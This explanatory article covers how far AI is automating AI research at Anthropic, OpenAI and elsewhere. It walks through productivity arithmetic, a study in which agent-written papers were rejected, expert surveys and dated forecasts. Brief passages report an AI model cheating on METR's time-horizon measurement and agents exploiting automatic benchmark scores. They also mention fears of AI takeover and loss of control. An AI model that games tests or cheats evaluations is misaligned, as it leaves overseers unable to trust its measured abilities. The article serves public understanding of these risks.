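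McCandlish wrote on 5 November that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. He promised that in the coming weeks Anthropic would publish new safety and security measures and its own analysis, including where it stood under the policy.

### What the companies count

Companies have published several other figures on automated research, most of which measure activity instead of progress.

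In May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic accepted into its main codebase. Before February 2025, its share was in the low single digits. Anthropic's leadership estimates that the share is above 90% if scripts and experimental code are included, according to The Decoder.

Anthropic also scores how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Claude still works under human supervision in these cases, so the figure is consistent with METR's finding that AI mostly assists. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may consistently misjudge its own contribution. The share also doesn't measure how important the work was. If Claude led 26 of 100 projects and most of those 26 were routine, it could be responsible for much less than 26% of the company's progress.

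Anthropic has also reported how much Claude can speed up training code. A computer can time the old and new versions and compare their results, so this is about as well specified as a research task gets. AI should do best on this kind of work, so these speedups are a poor guide to how well it does other research.

OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people decide what to work on. In the company's own measurements, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed successfully still needed a person to step in. Such a system can save a researcher a great deal of time, but it can't keep a research programme going overnight if it needs help that often.

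OpenAI is aiming for a more capable AI researcher by March 2028, according to The Indian Express. The two companies define their measures differently, so these figures don't show which has automated more.

### Why more output need not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten weeks. The researcher spends four weeks writing code, two weeks deciding what to try and interpreting the results, and four weeks waiting for experiments to run. An AI system makes the coding eight times as fast, which cuts it to half a week. The project now takes six and a half weeks, so it goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six weeks.

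The researcher could use the waiting time to write code for other projects. The company would then produce far more code, but if its chips were already busy, the extra experiments would only join a queue.

Anthropic reported in June that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. According to The Decoder, the company said this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. AI may write longer programs than people would for the same job, and some of the code may be for tools that nobody would have bothered to build before.

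METR's *Notes* include a finding from March 2026 that software project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed a benchmark's automatic tests. A company that counted every passing change as useful would have overestimated its useful output by about a factor of two.

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that an eightfold rise in code is still informative. If each line is as good and as concise as before, he finds that standard economic models all imply that coding agents more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. One simple way to see how this could work is to suppose that research output depends equally on code and on everything else:

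research output = √(code × everything else)

If code rises eightfold and everything else stays the same, output rises by √8, or about 2.8 times. If the formula gave code half as much weight, output would rise only about 1.7 times. Kwa stresses that others at METR disagree with him. His result is also about researchers' output, not how fast the company's models improve.

There is a similar gap in surveys between the gains people report and the gains their company makes. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 employees how much Claude Mythos Preview increased their output, and the median answer was a factor of four. The company thinks the real increase is somewhat lower.

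One way to exaggerate how much AI helps researchers is to treat speed as value. Suppose a researcher used to spend an hour a week making one chart. With AI, she makes ten in that hour, but only the first two help her decide anything. She makes charts ten times as fast and gets about twice the value from them. A survey by METR (2026) has separate questions about speed and value for this kind of reason.

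Nobody has settled how much a gain in researchers' productivity speeds up overall progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the fourfold productivity gain it had observed, or about a 40-fold gain. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* quotes this estimate but is very sceptical of it, and guesses that a fivefold speed-up in researchers' work would be enough.

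The invented project shows how such different numbers can arise. The researcher's own work takes six of the ten weeks. If AI speeds up all of it sixfold, her work takes one week, the experiments still take four, and the project finishes in half the time. But if her work had taken 5.1 weeks and the experiments 4.9, AI would have to make her 51 times as fast to halve the total. So a small difference in how long people wait for experiments can affect how much sooner a project finishes more than a large difference in how productive they feel.

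By the same arithmetic, the 12-fold gain in the October polls is compatible with METR's result. A researcher who did six weeks' work in half a week would finish the project in four and a half weeks, 2.2 times as fast as before. Staff could therefore report a 12-fold gain in good faith while the company's progress only doubled. This example doesn't make the polls reliable, since other shares of waiting time would give quite different answers.

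Productivity figures can also miss some of AI's effect. An AI system that suggests one better training method a month adds little code and saves few hours, but every later model may benefit. The performance of a company's new models is therefore a better measure of progress than its output of code, provided the benchmarks reflect the models' actual abilities.

### Two rejected papers

Benchmarks leave out much of what researchers do, including choosing a method when nobody has defined success in advance. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues tested this part of the work in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two then-unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering. The original authors then judged the agents' papers and rejected both.

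Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the two cases with GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar result, so the failure doesn't seem limited to one company's model.

Two cases are too few to show how often agents would fail. If agents produced acceptable papers half the time, two attempts would both fail in a quarter of such studies. At a 75% success rate, both would still fail about 6% of the time. Repeating one of the questions with a second model adds less evidence than testing a new question would.

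The choice of judges could also have affected the outcome. Authors who have spent months on a question know its pitfalls, but they may be hard on approaches unlike their own. Reviewers also reject many papers by human researchers.

The study still matters because it avoids several weaknesses of other tests. The answers hadn't been published, so the agents couldn't have learned them from papers. Unlike the coding agents on SpecBench, they had no automatic score to exploit, and people who understood the question assessed the whole work. The agents failed even though they could build and run what the research needed, so engineering wasn't the main obstacle to an acceptable result.

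This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR about AI as an assistant. An agent that does the engineering well can help a lot when a person chooses the question and notices when an analysis has gone wrong. The same agent could spend weeks on a flawed idea if no one corrected it.

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published in September, the technology writer Ramez Naam drew a more sceptical conclusion from the companies' figures. He read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If he is right, OpenAI's models had scored better elsewhere but had not yet improved at the work that matters most for a self-improvement loop.

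Naam wrote before METR published its results and had no access to the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate. But the increase was on well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how far the acceleration extends to broader ones. A company could double its progress on tasks that a computer can grade while its agents remained poor at choosing what to investigate.

Researchers could help show whether that is happening by repeating the test by Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models, on dozens of unpublished questions. Judges could assess the agents' papers alongside people's papers on the same questions, without knowing which came from agents. A rise in the agents' success rate would be a clearer warning than another increase in AI-written code, because it would mean that agents were taking over decisions that people still make.

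## Surveys and forecasts by experts

Researchers and forecasters have said in interviews, panels and dated predictions when they expect AI to take over the decisions people still make in AI research. No measurement can show when this will happen.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from other firms or nonprofits.

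The team invited 182 people. Seven participants had written papers on subjects such as self-improvement, eight came from workshops at AI conferences, and ten came through personal contacts or other participants' recommendations. The team deliberately included people with contrary views.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. In 18 interviews, people worried that automating this research would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they worried that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it.

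It is less clear how many participants expected an intelligence explosion. All but two were comfortable discussing one, or at least speculating about it, as the natural consequence of automating AI research. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported this as all but two saying that automation could lead to an explosion, which is a stronger claim because people can speculate about something they think unlikely. Participants in 16 interviews raised technical doubts about explosive growth, although only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

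The study's figures also depend on wording. According to its summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to keep more of their advanced research systems for internal use. In the detailed results, 20 participants gave a clear answer about systems able to do AI research. Half expected companies to keep these systems internal, a fifth expected public release, and the rest gave mixed answers. A single author developed the themes, and Anthropic's Claude sorted the answers for the charts.

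The sample could also exaggerate concern. Suppose only half of the 182 people invited saw a severe and urgent risk. If 22% of them accepted, but only 5.5% of the others did, the study would have found 20 participants who saw such a risk and five who didn't. The study is therefore better evidence of researchers' reasons than of how many researchers hold each view.

### The divide between companies and universities

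Most researchers at leading companies saw a clear path to automated AI research through gradual improvements. Academics were more divided and more sceptical about explosive growth, and several saw major obstacles.

Everyone from a leading company said that colleagues regularly discussed the subject. One doctoral student said that academics who raised it risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

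Participants offered several explanations for the divide. Company researchers had seen rapid progress first-hand and watched earlier objections fail. More sceptical participants noted that companies have to impress investors, which gives them a reason to exaggerate. Academic culture rewards criticism. People who already believe in rapid progress also tend to leave universities for AI companies, so the divide could exist even if working at a company changed nobody's mind.

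Optimists and sceptics agreed more about which part of research is hard. Fifteen participants distinguished coming up with ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the real difficulty was telling good ideas from bad ones. This fits the later experiment in which agents did all the engineering for two research papers but produced work that the original authors rejected.

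### A pilot forecast of threefold acceleration

METR (2025) worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask 18 people whether AI progress would become three times as fast. Eight were experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI trends. The other ten were "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions on many subjects.

The question used a measure called effective compute, which combines growth in computing power with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and its algorithms need only half as much compute to reach the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold.

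Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The median estimate was 20% among experts and 8% among superforecasters.

Both the superforecasters and the experts then answered again, assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Neither group would have learned much from AI succeeding at day-long research tasks, partly because many participants already expected this by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration would be more likely than not if an expert panel agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

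The groups disagreed far more about the consequences. They estimated the chances of four extreme events, including a disaster on the scale of COVID-19 and a doubling of the world's energy use within a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap didn't close when they assumed a threefold or even tenfold acceleration. Experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI had reached human-level general ability, while superforecasters pointed to physical barriers and human intervention.

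Only eight experts took part, so replacing one or two of them could have changed the median considerably. METR calls the results suggestive and notes that some participants seem to have understood the definitions differently.

The two-year period in the threefold question has to begin by January 2027 to fit before 2029. If progress ran at twice the 2018–2024 pace in the first year, it would have to run at four times that pace in the second. The rough doubling that METR later found in Anthropic's progress would therefore not be enough, even if every company had sped up equally.

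### Forecasts with dates

Forecasts made in 2026 concern several different events. *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) considers when a model could train its own successor. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, considers when AI could replace software engineers. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) considers the same question for AI researchers and then for all office work. Elon Musk has given a date for his company, xAI, according to the Los Angeles Times.

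| Event | Forecast | Made in |
|---|---|---|
| xAI fully automates the improvement of its models | Possibly by the end of 2026, and no later than 2027 (Musk) | March 2026 |
| Automated Coder: a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Median of mid-2028 (Kokotajlo) | April 2026 |
| A leading model can train its successor without people | 30% by the end of 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 (Clark) | May 2026 |
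| Superhuman AI Researcher: a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI: AI can do all office work better than top experts | 35–65% before 2028 (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 |

A company could pass the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone while people still contributed a lot. Suppose AI alone would produce 100 units of progress a year, the best people without AI 60, and the two together 300. The company would rather give up the people than the AI, even though the people triple its progress.

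Clark's event is less demanding in one respect, because it would count even if the model trained its successor more slowly than people could. Even so, he gave it a 30% chance by the end of 2027, while the AI Futures Project now considers its own milestone likely by then.

People may also disagree about whether these events have happened. Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility may pass to AI gradually, so there may never be an obvious "last" model built by people.

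Clark bases his forecast mainly on public evidence that AI can do much of the engineering. For example, the best score on a test of reproducing published research rose from about 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a test of post-training small models, the best agents scored 25–28%, while versions post-trained by human researchers scored 51%.

Clark thinks a model will probably not be able to train its successor in 2027, because AI research may sometimes need original ideas, which AI has yet to produce in a major way. If no model can do so by the end of 2028, he would conclude that the current approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Musk both have a commercial interest in how people see AI progress. Outsiders can check the public results that Clark cites, but his probabilities are a personal judgement.

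### Revisions after METR's November report

Within days, METR's November report on Anthropic led several forecasters to predict earlier dates. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, by thezvi, reports that Eli Lifland's median moved from about 2030 to 2027.

Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast by November 2026. Even their most aggressive forecast, made less than three months earlier, had given that less than a 4% chance. They tried several ways of extending recent trends to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive:

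- Changes in how much of its research Anthropic has automated point to late 2027.
- Employees' own reports of how much AI helps them point to mid-2028.
- The group's existing model, restricted to cases that match the 1.7 figure, gives a median of February 2027. The date moves later if AI's effect was only 1.2 times in May.

These estimates aren't independent, because most of them rely on evidence from Anthropic. The 1.7 figure is also uncertain. METR would not be surprised if total progress were only 1.3 times or as much as 3 times as fast as before. If AI caused 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.06 or 1.4 times as fast as before, so AI's own effect would be a speed-up of about 1.2 times (1.3 ÷ 1.06) or 2.1 times (3 ÷ 1.4). Lifland and colleagues published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent, and they could not firmly establish why their model had been wrong.

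The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months, according to thezvi. thezvi himself puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also thinks many of them should have revised their forecasts months earlier, because the companies had already described similar progress.

Because these forecasters were all reacting to one report, their new forecasts could all be wrong if METR overestimated AI's effect.

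### What sceptical researchers say

Peter Bentley called the idea of AI generating ever better AI by itself "nonsense", but he told Live Science that computer systems have improved themselves for decades through evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning. He considers it much harder to build AI that can do the research behind a more powerful successor and no longer depends on human expertise and physical computing infrastructure.

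John Thickstun of Cornell thinks much of the fear comes from the idea of a runaway superintelligence. He told the Los Angeles Times that prominent researchers have tried for years to get AI models to train and improve new ones, but have achieved minor improvements and no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied that companies are now much closer to such leaps, citing Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is done by AI.

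A doctoral student interviewed by Field and colleagues explained why creative leaps might be hard for AI. Most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but machine learning models tend to learn what is typical. It is hard to train a model to recognise the valuable ideas in advance, because even experts with decades of experience struggle to do so.

Clark agrees that AI can't yet invent radically new ideas, but thinks it may not need to. He argues that AI research advances mostly by making systems bigger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. He and Thickstun disagree more about how much progress depends on rare insights than about what AI can do now. If Clark is right, AI could keep improving itself without such insights, though more slowly.

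In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam challenges the measurements behind many forecasts. Using data from OpenAI and Google on the tasks that AI does inside the companies, he calculates that AI succeeds 80% of the time on tasks that take people about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmark scores are 33 times as long for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam thinks benchmarks favour tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, while real work is messier.

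A constant 33-fold gap would only delay automation, by about five doublings, or 20 months if task lengths double every four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the gap is widening, because task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts had implied.

Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates a much smaller gap between METR's tasks and random tasks inside AI companies, a factor of two or three that doesn't seem to be growing rapidly. That estimate appears to use a 50% success rate instead of 80%, which may explain part of the disagreement.

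Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but did not rule out every other kind of input.

### How earlier forecasts turned out

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published its best-known forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues), a scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. The forecasters considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. A forecaster who gives 2027 a 20% chance, and every other year less, can still think 2030 or later is more likely than not.

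*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised this to about 75%. According to Second Thoughts, the 65% mostly reflected measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. The measure closest to recursive self-improvement was how much AI was speeding up work, and the AI 2027 group's own estimate of this was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted.

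By November, the same group estimated that AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. Such a large change in nine months could mean that AI's contribution rose very quickly, that the first estimate was too low, or that the second is too high. The group also used different evidence for the two estimates.

The group has also changed its methods. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was that, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he had cut the time horizon he thought such a system would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder. They now preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers.

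Other forecasters have underestimated AI. The Redwood Research post revises an earlier forecast that AI would manage tasks about four times as long as METR's when the results were cheap and easy to check. The figure now seems to be about 20 times. Ryan Greenblatt's forecast of a speed-up of at most 1.3 times in 2026 also looks too low if METR is right.

One company researcher in the 2025 interviews assumed that time horizons would double every four months and thought they might reach 40 hours after another five doublings. On that schedule, time horizons would have been about six hours in June 2026. METR's usual method gave 11.3 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result is unreliable because the model cheated.

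Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to make that prediction more precise before it could be tested, and calls it unlikely to come true. The predicted date is now only months away, and METR found in October that AI could not yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model.
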